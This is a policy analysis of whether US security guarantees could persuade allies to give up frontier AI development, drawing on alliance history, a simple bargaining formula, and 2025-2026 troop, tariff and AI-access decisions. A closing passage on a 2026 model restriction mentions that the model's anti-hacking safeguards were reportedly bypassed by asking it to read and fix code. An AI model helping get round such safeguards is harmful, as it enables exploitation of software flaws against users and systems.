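# Doubts about US security commitments and Washington's ability to persuade allies to forgo frontier AI

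## What allies would be asked to give up, and what Washington could offer

The United States has promised to defend several dozen countries if another state attacks them. A few artificial intelligence (AI) governance researchers have suggested that it could use such promises, along with money and technology, to persuade other governments to limit the AI they build at home. An ally would accept only if it expected Washington to keep its side of the deal. Since January 2025 Washington has pressed its allies to spend more on their own defence, cut its forces in Europe, put tariffs on treaty partners and limited their access to the most capable American AI models. This record affects how much an ally would trust a new promise, and so whether American protection could still persuade it to limit its AI.

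### The alliances

NATO, the largest of the alliances, joins the United States and Canada with thirty European states under the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and every other member must help with whatever action it "deems necessary", which may or may not include armed force. Members have invoked the article once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Japan, South Korea and Australia each have a separate treaty with the United States that commits the parties to meet a common danger according to their own constitutional processes. These commitments, known as security guarantees, do not oblige an American president to send troops, so much of their value depends on what allies and their enemies expect a president to do.

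The US guarantee relies on extended deterrence, which means discouraging an attack on an ally by threatening to respond on its behalf, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This threat is harder to believe than a threat to defend one's own cities, because carrying it out could put American cities at risk. Washington has tried to make it more credible by stationing troops in places such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, where an attacker would probably have to kill Americans at the outset. Retrenchment, a reduction of US forces and military responsibilities abroad, can therefore worry an ally even when the treaty has not changed.

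The United States and its allies have argued for decades over burden-sharing, the division of the cost of common defence between them. A president who says that protection depends on an ally's military budget is attaching a condition to the security guarantee, and a demand about AI would be another condition of the same type.

### What an ally would forgo

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few American and Chinese companies now build. An ally that forgoes it would agree not to train models above a set limit of capability or computing power, but could still use AI built elsewhere. Its hospitals, banks and army could go on running American models, and its universities could train small ones, but a national champion could not train models to compete with the most capable ones.

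Inspectors would need a limit they can measure. The usual choice is computing power, because a government can count it before a model exists, whereas capabilities often show up only after training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the calculations done in training). By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, some ten thousand times as much as GPT-2, and the largest runs could reach 2 × 10^29 by 2030. A run of that size would need tens of millions of advanced chips, about 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

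At those prices a limit would bind very few allies, since most could not afford to reach it. A fixed limit of 10^26 would leave an ally further behind the frontier each year, while a limit set a certain distance behind the best American model would rise as that model improved. Better algorithms complicate both versions because they get more capability out of the same computing power, and Belfield accepts that schemes of this type would be much less attractive if such advances were large.

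The ally would also have to let outsiders monitor its computing. Belfield's scheme includes a registry of advanced chips, audits of suppliers and data centres, and reports on very large cloud-computing jobs.

An ally that forgoes frontier AI also gives up part of its hedge, meaning an alternative it keeps in case a partner fails to deliver. Sovereign AI, the common name for models, chips or data centres that a state controls and no foreign government can switch off, can serve as such a hedge. A mediocre national model may be unable to compete commercially with an American one and still be worth having if the American one becomes unavailable.

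### Who has proposed a bargain

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) comes closer than any other essay to proposing American protection in exchange for restraint in AI development. Justen expects advanced AI to bring great wealth and power to the country that hosts its developers, and considers what the US government might offer, in its own interest, to get agreements on who builds the next systems and how. The possible offers include money, infrastructure, monitored access to private frontier models, a say in important decisions, and help with national security. The security help could include American protection in a regional or global conflict, which in extreme cases could mean bringing a state under the US nuclear umbrella. Justen reasons that fewer states will feel they have to race if they can enjoy the security benefits of advanced AI while leaving most of the development to the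 United States.

The essay names Taiwan as a partner that might get more protection, but in return Washington wants a secure supply of chips and tighter export controls against competitors, not an end to Taiwan's own advanced AI development. Justen suspects that benefits may not be enough for a state that must sacrifice its own advanced AI programme, and that the United States may have to share power.

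Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, whereas power-sharing shifts it, for instance by handing over a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), offensive military technology, or a veto over key decisions about development and deployment. Justen calls the line fuzzy, since a lucrative payment that nobody can take back also starts to look like power. Protection counts as a benefit because the ally gains no say over American AI and Washington can withdraw what it gave. By Justen's reasoning, then, a security guarantee alone is probably not enough to persuade an ally with a serious AI programme to give it up.

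The other difficulty is credibility. Justen distinguishes benefits that are hard to verify from those that are easy to revoke. A government can confirm that it has received cash more easily than it can confirm that it has a place under a nuclear umbrella. Access to a model that stays on American servers is easy to revoke. Both kinds of benefit require more trust than cash does, and a package of protection and model access includes one of each. In a footnote written in 2024, before the events that now make the point pressing, Justen adds that if the United States walked back its NATO assurances, its future commitments would be less credible.

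Most of Justen's remedies are familiar from arms control: a record of kept promises, outside inspection, ratified treaties, penalties fixed in advance (perhaps with assets in escrow), and small steps that either side can reverse. They could all stop working at a late stage, because if other governments came to believe that advanced AI would soon let the United States break its commitments without serious consequences, they might refuse even a deal they would otherwise want.

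In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a formal model to explain why reversibility matters. In the model, a leader and a laggard each accumulate knowledge over time. Research brings benefits along the way, but some discoveries harm both sides, and whoever first reaches "transformative" AI gains a great advantage at the other's expense. The leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if the laggard stays out of the dangerous part of the race.

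Sharing knowledge with the laggard avoids two problems with paying it to stop racing. If the leader promises yearly payments, it will have no reason to keep paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. If the leader makes a single large payment instead, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, and the leader knows this, so it continues to share.

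When small, near-term advances in AI are worth little, a leader can keep a laggard out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. When those advances are worth more and the final prize is large, the two avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough to force a deal. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can survive imperfect monitoring. Their historical case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which offers countries civilian nuclear help in return for a promise not to build the bomb. They count about 40 countries that could build one and only nine that have, though they grant that alliance nuclear umbrellas also played a part.

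The model is about rivals, but it also applies to allies. A security guarantee is more like the yearly payment than the shared knowledge. An ally that let its engineers disperse in return for protection, or for access to AI models alone, could not rejoin the race if the protection or access ended. The model leaves out the United States' own reasons to defend its allies, such as bases, trade and the containment of rivals, which would remain after an ally gave up its AI programme. How far those reasons reassure an ally depends on whether it thinks whoever is president shares them.

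Belfield's proposal relies on access to chips rather than a promise of defence. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", which Belfield likens to the NPT, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country without certified safeguards. An International AI Agency would help design the safeguards and monitor compliance. The threat of losing access is strong because chips become outdated quickly, so no country could rely on a stockpile for long. The agreement would bar "excessively risky" training runs, but not frontier AI development as such. Belfield also sketches a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier AI together, which is closer to Justen's power-sharing because allies would have a share in the AI itself. One difficulty for Washington is that several of the allies it might pressure also control part of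 the chip supply chain, whose key firms Belfield places in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Other well-known plans do not involve allies forgoing frontier AI in exchange for protection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) directs its non-proliferation measures at terrorists and other rogue actors, and relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain rival states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, has drafted an international agreement that would bind every country, including the United States and China.

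### What is on the table

There is no public sign that any US government has asked an ally to forgo frontier AI, in return for protection or anything else. Essays and models discuss such a bargain. The nearest precedent is Washington's long effort to keep its allies from building nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration also opposes the kind of agreement that would most naturally include such a bargain. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI (Gulf News, *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*). Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China signed the call. Trump put the Department of Justice in charge of monitoring AI and said he would not "stifle growth"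 of something bigger than the industrial revolution (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

The administration has been readier to talk with China. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September during a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump prefers that term to artificial intelligence) and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Beijing confirmed both a day later, calling the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two texts. In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the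 two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. On 20 November Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few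 results* (2026). At the start of December 2026, the two countries had a dialogue, an agreed incident channel and two spoken understandings, but no published limit on what either may train. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of this gives the allies a role. Trump continued to oppose global rules at the Shenzhen meeting, where he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. At the briefing where he announced the guardrails, Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which is bad news for any ally that hoped to host computing it could not afford to own.

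### The ally's choice as a formula

Suppose Washington made the offer. Let V be the value to the ally of being defended, p1 the chance that the United States defends it if it accepts, and p0 the chance if it refuses. Let A be the value of the model access that comes with accepting, and q the chance that the access continues. Let F be the expected value of the ally's own frontier programme, including its value as insurance.

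An ally that accepts can expect p1V + qA. One that refuses can expect p0V + F. It should accept when the first sum is larger, which rearranges to:

$$(p_1 - p_0)V + qA > F$$

The left side is what the offer is worth. A counts only access that a refusing ally would not get, so it is zero if American companies sell the same models to everybody. The chance q is also below one for real allies. In September 2026, for example, Reporter.gr described a White House request that American models undergo testing in the United States before Britain's AI Security Institute sees them.

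The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the parts interact. V is 100 and A is 20 throughout.

| Invented case | p1 | p0 | q | Protection | Access | Offer worth | Ally's answer if F = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable patron | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 40 | 18 | 58 | Accepts |
| Unreliable patron | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 32 | Refuses |
| Protection certain either way | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 18 | 18 | Refuses |
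| Unreliable patron that punishes refusal | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 50 | 12 | 62 | Accepts |

If the patron is unreliable, the offer loses nearly half its value and the ally turns it down. The ally would still accept if its own programme were worth only 10, because the offer is worth 32. Much of the disagreement over American reliability and AI is ultimately about F.

An ally that fully trusts the United States to defend it gains no extra protection by agreeing to forgo frontier AI, because it would be defended anyway. However much it values that protection, its only reason to accept is the offer of model access.

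The patron is no more reliable in the last case than in the second. The ally accepts instead of refusing only because refusal now cuts the chance of protection to 0.1. Doubt about whether Washington keeps its word therefore weakens the offer by lowering p1 and q, while doubt about whether it will defend an ally that defies it strengthens the offer by lowering p0.

Doubt could also leave the protection term unchanged. If p1 and p0 both fell by 0.3 from their values in the first case, to 0.6 and 0.2, the gap would still be 0.4 and protection would still contribute 40. Polls or speeches showing that allies trust the United States less are therefore not enough to establish whether or how this gap has changed.

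The formula is awkward for treaty allies because Article 5 contains no clause about AI, so a NATO member already has a claim to protection whether or not it trains large models. Washington could make its promise more believable to allies that accept, and there is some room for that where an ally has come to doubt it. Otherwise it has to threaten those that refuse with breaking a promise it has already made. Taiwan has had no defence treaty with the United States since 1980, so a guarantee there would be something new to offer. That may be why Justen uses Taiwan as the example of extra protection.

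The threat is also less reliable than the figure of 62 implies. The calculation assumes that the ally's belief in the promise to those who comply stays at 0.6 even after Washington makes its defence conditional. If that belief falls below 0.48, the ally refuses. The calculation also assumes that F stays at 50, but a government that has just received such a threat might well place more value on AI that nobody else can switch off. And F is the ally's own private estimate. Justen warns that states which expect rewards for slowing down may speed up first to gain bargaining power, so any ally that saw this offer coming would have good reason to start building, or at least to announce that it had.

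## Spending demands, troop cuts and tariffs since January 2025

For an ally weighing an American offer on AI, the best evidence of American reliability is how Washington treats its allies now. Besides the spending demands, troop cuts and tariffs, President Trump's second administration has started a war without consulting its European allies and tried to acquire the territory of one of them. But it has also kept its defence treaties in force, and several of its threats led to much less than Trump first announced.

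### The 5% pledge and "NATO 3.0"

From 2014, NATO members aimed to spend 2% of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence. Trump called for 5% in January 2025, and at a summit in The Hague that June the allies promised to reach it by 2035. Under the summit declaration, at least 3.5% of GDP must go to core defence, such as soldiers and weapons. Up to 1.5% can go to related spending on infrastructure, network security, civil preparedness and the arms industry. Members must submit a plan to NATO each year and will review the target in 2029.

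NATO estimated in August 2025 that its European members and Canada were together spending 2.27% of GDP, and that only Poland, Lithuania and Latvia had passed 3.5%, so most of the promised increase was still to come. France and Britain are struggling to meet their targets, according to RAND's *How the United States Retrenches Matters* (2026), a study of how four large allies would respond to further American withdrawals. The deadline for meeting them falls six years after Trump's term ends.

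Spain refused the new figure. Its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said 2.1% would be enough, and Trump replied that he would make Spain pay twice as much in a trade deal. A month later Spain got the same tariff as every other member of the European Union (EU), because Washington had negotiated with the EU as a whole.

In its National Security Strategy of December 2025, the administration said it might offer better terms on trade, technology sharing and arms purchases to countries that take more responsibility for their own regions and align their export controls with American ones. This resembles the bargain that AI governance researchers have in mind, since technology is part of what those countries would get in return, but Washington was asking for defence effort and export controls, not for limits on an ally's own AI. Coffey (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative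 American think tank, compares the strategy with Trump's first one. In 2017 the administration described Europe as an important partner and Russia as a threat, whereas in 2025 it dwelt on Europe's political and cultural failings and did not even describe Russia as a competitor.

The Pentagon calls its plan for the alliance "NATO 3.0". European members and Canada would take over the conventional defence of Europe, and the United States would provide backup, including nuclear weapons, only if they needed it, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *US defense review presses NATO allies to prove they are taking the lead in Europe* (2026). The administration has already reduced the forces it plans to contribute to NATO operations in a crisis, according to RAND. Fakti's *US postpones decision on its troops in Europe until 2027* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief,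 told EU defence ministers in November 2026 that Europeans had moved almost immediately to fill the gaps, and thanked France in particular.

If NATO 3.0 works, European allies will need less American help to defend themselves, so Washington will be less able to offer protection in exchange for other concessions. The nuclear guarantee would be the hardest part of that protection to replace.

### Greenland

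Trump repeatedly called for the United States to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of its NATO ally Denmark, and refused to rule out using military or economic force. On 17 January 2026 he announced a 10% tariff on goods from Denmark and seven other European NATO members (Norway, Sweden, Finland, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain), to start in February and rise to 25% in June unless the United States could buy the island. The European Parliament responded by suspending work on the EU's trade deal with Washington. On 21 January Trump met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, at Davos, said they had the framework of an agreement, and dropped the tariffs.

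The *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, which Denmark, Greenland and the United States signed in New York on 22 September 2026, reaffirms Danish sovereignty and recognises the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The United States may expand its existing base at Pituffik and open new defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. Any further site requires mutual consent. A proposal that a joint committee cannot settle within 90 days goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers.

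The Greenland agreement has no expiry date and would remain in force if Greenland became independent, according to CBS News' *Trump signs Greenland deal giving U.S. broad military authority on the island*. It bars countries outside NATO from setting up bases without the parties' consent and tightens screening of foreign investment. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the agreement gives the United States "permanent control over security and all other needs" in Greenland. That claim is hard to reconcile with the text, which requires consent for each new base.

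Washington already had most of these rights. Financial Express' *From annexation threat to Arctic deal* quotes Ole Wæver, a professor of international relations in Copenhagen, who called the new deal "very close to the 1951 treaty", and William James, a researcher in Singapore, who made a similar judgment. The deal adds the two named sites, provisions for the planned Golden Dome missile defence system and the investment rules. If Washington could have had these additions by asking, its threats gained it almost nothing.

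Coffey considers Greenland perhaps the most damaging episode of Trump's second term, and thinks policymakers in Washington still underestimate the harm to trust. Other disputes have raised doubts about whether the United States would come to an ally's defence. Over Greenland, the United States itself refused to rule out using force against an ally, and no American promise of protection covers that case. Allies could also take some reassurance from the outcome, since Denmark gave up no territory and the tariffs never took effect.

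### The Iran war and Ukraine

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. *European Hunger Games* (Cook, 2026), a Newsweek investigation, describes how three European allies restricted American use of their bases. In March, Italy stopped American bombers bound for the Middle East from landing at Sigonella, its air base in Sicily, after the Americans reportedly failed to ask permission. Britain at first allowed only a narrow set of defensive operations from its bases, then let US forces use them against Iranian missile sites involved in attacks on shipping. Spain barred American aircraft taking part in the war from two jointly operated bases and closed its airspace to them, and Trump threatened to cut off trade.

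Article 5 did not oblige allies to help, because before the war began Iran had not attacked a NATO member in the area the treaty covers. Washington has still treated their willingness to help as a test of the alliance. In April the administration considered moving troops from member states that had not helped to those that had, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Kravchenko's *Bloomberg: US sent NATO countries a questionnaire*. Colby defends Washington's position by arguing that Europe also has an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from Iran and that American forces need "predictability" about the bases they use.

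Ukraine is not an ally, but European governments watch its treatment closely. The United States suspended military aid and intelligence to Kyiv for about a week in March 2025. Since that summer, European allies have paid for many of the American weapons Ukraine receives through PURL, a NATO-backed scheme. *Ανησυχίες στο ΝΑΤΟ για το αποτέλεσμα στις ενδιάμεσες*, an article in the Greek outlet Proto Thema that relays a Politico report, says that in the autumn of 2026 Washington cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, the American satellite internet service, and Trump renewed his contacts with Vladimir Putin. Of the events in this record, the Starlink cutoff is most like losing an AI model, because an army had built a foreign digital service into its operations and then lost it during a war.

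### Troop cuts in Europe and the Pentagon's questionnaire

About 80,000 US troops serve in Europe, though totals vary with the date and how rotating units are counted. An analysis for the US Congress put the number at around 86,000 in March 2026, according to Fakti. The cuts began in October 2025, when the Army brought home an infantry brigade from Romania and neighbouring countries without replacing it. On 1 May 2026, Trump ordered 5,000 troops out of Germany after a quarrel with the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, over comments about the Iran war. By the end of that month, the Pentagon had reduced its combat brigades in Europe from four to three, Kravchenko reports.

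Poland also lost troops when about 4,000 soldiers from a Texas-based brigade did not deploy there in May as planned, according to Cook. Poland spends a larger share of its GDP on defence than any other NATO member, so low defence spending cannot explain the decision. Allies could not infer from this case that good behaviour secures American troops.

In June the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of all US forces in Europe. According to a document reported by Reuters, the Pentagon was to prepare at least four sets of options for him by 6 November (Stewart, 2026, *Exclusive-Pentagon's NATO review preparing troop options for Hegseth by November 6*). Allies feared he would cut up to 25,000 troops, nearly a third of the total, and punish governments that had not supported the Iran war.

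By mid-November they expected a cut of about 5,000 troops because Washington had looked favourably on their higher defence budgets, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). It is unclear whether these are the 5,000 troops Trump had already ordered out of Germany. AFP's *US to delay review of military presence in Europe* (2026) reports that diplomats in Brussels now expect the announcement in 2027. As of 1 December, the Pentagon had published nothing.

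In the defence authorisation law of December 2025, Congress barred the Pentagon from keeping fewer than 76,000 troops in Europe for more than 45 days unless it first certifies to Congress that the reduction serves American security. Cutting 5,000 troops from 80,000 would leave the total just below that level. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a smaller US military role abroad, doubts that such limits would survive in court. Proto Thema also quotes her as saying that Trump has shown he is willing to ignore the courts.

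As part of the review, the Pentagon sent allied capitals a questionnaire in August. The Pentagon asked whether each government had been "publicly supportive" of Trump's foreign policy, whether it bought American weapons, and whether it restricted American use of its bases and would lift the restrictions. It also asked whether each government had spoken out against "made in Europe" rules for military purchases and, if not, whether it would. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Secret MAGA Loyalty Test to Allies Is Leaked* reports these details from a document that Bloomberg obtained.

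Officials who spoke to Cook described a shorter, milder questionnaire about military spending, arms industries, contributions to joint operations and access to bases. Several said it did not explicitly mention the Iran war, although Kravchenko lists a question about strikes on Iran. One eastern European official said no earlier administration had sent allies such a questionnaire. Others pointed out that the Pentagon could have got the same information through NATO or its military attachés, which suggests that part of the purpose was to make allies answer.

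Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, argues in *This is How NATO Dies* (2026) that the review is a loyalty test that could destroy the alliance. He says it puts loyalty above common interests and divides the allies. Rutte defended the review and said it was bringing NATO closer together.

The questionnaire is more relevant to a bargain over AI than the troop numbers are. The Pentagon treated a government's public statements and purchasing rules as relevant to where American soldiers serve, although the North Atlantic Treaty mentions neither. The Pentagon could also ask about national AI models. But the answers may have little effect on the final decision, and allies can only guess at the consequences of a wrong answer until the review appears.

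Allies have still competed to host American troops. Poland and Romania have told Washington that they are the best hosts, and an official told Cook that Estonia was competing with its neighbour Lithuania. Vytautas Leškevičius, a former Lithuanian envoy to NATO, compared the rivalry to *The Hunger Games* and called it deeply unhealthy. The competition shows that governments on the alliance's eastern border, at least, strongly want more American protection even though they doubt it.

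### South Korea, Japan and Australia

Washington has pressed its Asian allies mainly for money. In June 2025 the Pentagon's spokesman said that the 5% pledge in Europe had set a standard for Asian allies too, and in the National Security Strategy the administration urged Japan and South Korea to spend more.

South Korea hosts about 28,500 US troops. Under a cost-sharing agreement from October 2024, before Trump's return, it pays about 1.52 trillion won (roughly $1.1 billion) towards them in 2026, with increases linked to inflation until 2030. Trump had said during his campaign that it should pay $10 billion a year. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon was considering moving about 4,500 of the troops elsewhere, which the Pentagon denied. Congress then restricted reductions below 28,500 in the same law that protects troop levels in Europe. The National Defense Strategy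 of January 2026 gives South Korea primary responsibility for deterring North Korea, with more limited American support, which is much the same division of labour as in NATO 3.0.

Washington and Seoul combined defence and trade commitments in a joint fact sheet in November 2025. South Korea said it would raise defence spending to 3.5% of GDP as soon as possible, buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030 and provide $33 billion of support for US forces in the country. It also confirmed a promise to invest $350 billion in the United States. In return, Washington set most tariffs on Korean goods at 15%, restated its commitment to defend South Korea with nuclear weapons if necessary, and supported Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines.

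This package shows that Washington can still get an ally to make concessions in other fields in exchange for protection and sensitive technology. But the terms soon came into question. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise the tariff on South Korea to 25%, complaining that the country's parliament had not yet approved the deal.

Japan hosts about 55,000 US troops, more than any other country. It pays roughly 211 billion yen a year towards their costs under an agreement that runs until March 2027. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tokyo had cancelled a meeting of foreign and defence ministers after the Pentagon asked it to spend 3.5% of GDP on defence. A new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, later brought Japan's target of 2% forward by two years, to the fiscal year that ended in March 2026.

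In June 2025 Hegseth also asked Australia to spend 3.5% of GDP on defence. That month the Pentagon opened a review of AUKUS, the agreement under which Australia is to buy American nuclear-powered submarines and contribute $3 billion to the shipyards that build them. The review ended in December with the agreement intact, but for half a year Australia had been unsure whether the largest defence purchase in its history would go ahead.

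Asian governments have reason to interpret this record differently from European ones. Washington says it is reducing its role in Europe partly to concentrate on China, so the pullback that alarms Poland could mean more American attention for Japan.

### Tariffs and the deals behind them

In 2025 Trump put tariffs on most countries by declaring an economic emergency, then lowered them for governments that made deals. The EU accepted a general rate of 15%. It said it would buy $750 billion of American energy and expected its companies to invest $600 billion in the United States by 2028, and it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Japan got 15% in return for $550 billion of investment in projects Trump would select. Canada withdrew a tax on digital companies to keep negotiations going, but Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods to 35% in August and broke off talks in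 October over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario. Goods that met the terms of the North American trade agreement, the USMCA, stayed exempt. Australian goods faced the minimum rate of 10%. Australia made no tariff deal, but it eased its rules on American beef and signed an agreement on critical minerals.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not use an economic emergency to impose across-the-board tariffs without Congress, as Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) reports. He replaced them with a 10% surcharge under another law, which limited it to 150 days. When the surcharge expired on 24 July, new tariffs replaced it under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a president to act against unfair foreign trade practices. The stated reason was that 60 economies had failed to ban imports made with forced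 labour, or to enforce a ban. Those economies supply about 99.4% of American imports, according to National Law Review's *USTR Imposes New Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs* (2026).

On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed further tariffs on 14 economies, this time over excess manufacturing capacity. The table compares the 2025 rates with the July tariffs and the November proposals, whose rates come from National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Steel, aluminium, cars and some other goods fall under separate tariffs.

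| Ally | General rate in 2025 | Main concession | In force since July 2026 | Proposed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 15% | $750bn of energy purchases, $600bn of investment | 10%, including ordinary duties | 15%, or 20% if talks fail |
| Japan | 15% | $550bn of investment | 12.5%, including ordinary duties | 15%, or 20% if talks fail |
| South Korea | 15% | $350bn of investment | 12.5%, including ordinary duties | 15%, or 25% if talks fail |
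| Canada | 35%, USMCA goods exempt | Withdrew digital tax | 10% on top of ordinary duties, USMCA goods exempt | None |
| Australia | 10% | Beef access, minerals agreement | 12.5% on top of ordinary duties | None |

The total duty on an ally's goods depends partly on whether the new US tariff rate includes ordinary duties. National Law Review's *Trump Administration's New Section 301 Tariffs Reach Nearly All U.S. Imports* (2026) gives the example of electrical switches with an ordinary duty of 6.5%. For switches from the EU, the new tariff adds 3.5 points, for a total of 10%. By the same method, switches from Norway, which is in NATO but not the EU, would pay 12.5% on top of the ordinary duty, or 19% in total.

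The November tariffs would include those already in force, so they would add at most 5 percentage points for the EU and 2.5 for Japan and South Korea. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations* (2026) emphasises that they are "not yet in effect". A hearing opens on 25 January 2027.

The July tariff rates depend mainly on whether a country has banned, or promised to ban, imports made with forced labour. Countries get no discount for being US allies. Goods from Australia, Norway, Turkey and the Philippines, all treaty allies, face the same 12.5% tariff as goods from China, which also face older tariffs.

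Allies that made deals have done somewhat better. After the court removed the legal basis for the 2025 tariffs, the administration could have used the new ones to exceed the 15% rate it had agreed with the EU, Japan and South Korea. Its proposals keep to that rate, but include higher ones that Washington could impose if it decided that an ally had not honoured its commitments. The limits that allies obtained through concessions have therefore held so far, but the United States decides whether those concessions are good enough. A promise of protection in return for restraint on AI would raise the same difficulty, with much higher stakes.

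### What the pressure achieved

The administration says Trump got what earlier presidents had only asked for. Olivia Wales, a deputy White House press secretary, said in a statement carried by Proto Thema that he had done more for NATO than anyone, citing the 5% pledge, the larger American presence in Greenland and his efforts to end the war in Ukraine. She added that allies should have supported the United States against Iran. Colby has praised Germany, Poland and the Scandinavian countries for their efforts, and told reporters in August that he hoped "to see more from countries like the United Kingdom".

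Trump has some claim to credit for the allies' promise to spend 5% of GDP on defence. American presidents had complained about European defence budgets for decades, but none before him had obtained such a promise. Spending was already rising before he returned to office, however. By NATO's figures, European members and Canada went from about 1.4% of GDP in 2014 to about 2% in 2024, with much of the increase coming after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. RAND attributes the allies' recent efforts to both the threat from Russia and the growing prospect in 2025 that the United States would pull back.

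If the second cause is real, the policy worked partly because governments that were less sure of American protection paid for more of their own weapons. Washington wanted that result in defence, but a bargain over frontier AI would need allies to forgo their own systems and rely on Washington.

### After the midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They will have at least 54 of the 100 seats in the Senate and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 in the House of Representatives (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). The cost of living, tariffs and the Iran war were important issues in the campaign. From January the new majorities can investigate the administration, block some of its legislation and hold up appointments (Financial Express, 2026, *US Midterms 2026*).

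Before the vote, European diplomats told Politico they feared that after a heavy defeat, a president blocked by Congress at home might turn to foreign policy, where he has more freedom, and withdraw thousands more troops. In the first month after the election, the opposite seemed more likely. Reports of the smaller troop cut appeared eleven days after the vote, and Fakti describes relations between Washington and NATO as improving.

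The administration announced the November tariffs three weeks after the vote, although about two-thirds of voters had told an Associated Press survey that Trump's policies had made the economy worse. Ron Wyden, the Democrat who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, promised to use every tool he had to end the tariffs, but few would work quickly. Trump can veto a repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require 13 more senators and about 35 more representatives than the Democrats have. Marketplace notes that some Democrats also support some of the tariffs, particularly those on China.

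Congress has struggled to learn what the Pentagon plans. According to a former Czech defence official who spoke to Cook, Republican senator Thom Tillis told a meeting with European participants in November that the administration had not kept lawmakers informed about its review of forces in Europe. Democratic committee chairs will be able to summon the officials responsible from January, probably before Hegseth announces his decision.

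## How Washington has rationed allied access to frontier AI

Troop levels and tariffs are evidence of American reliability in general. An ally that forgoes frontier AI would also depend on American companies for its most capable models, and Washington showed twice in 2026 that it could withhold them. In June, the US government barred all foreign users from two Anthropic models. In September, it asked two companies to keep their newest models from Britain's official testers until American officials had examined them.

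### The June restriction

Anthropic, an American AI company, had released its newest model in two versions. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, and only selected organisations could use it, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Without the safeguards, the model could find previously unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

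On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

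The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not confirm this to Congress and said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks".

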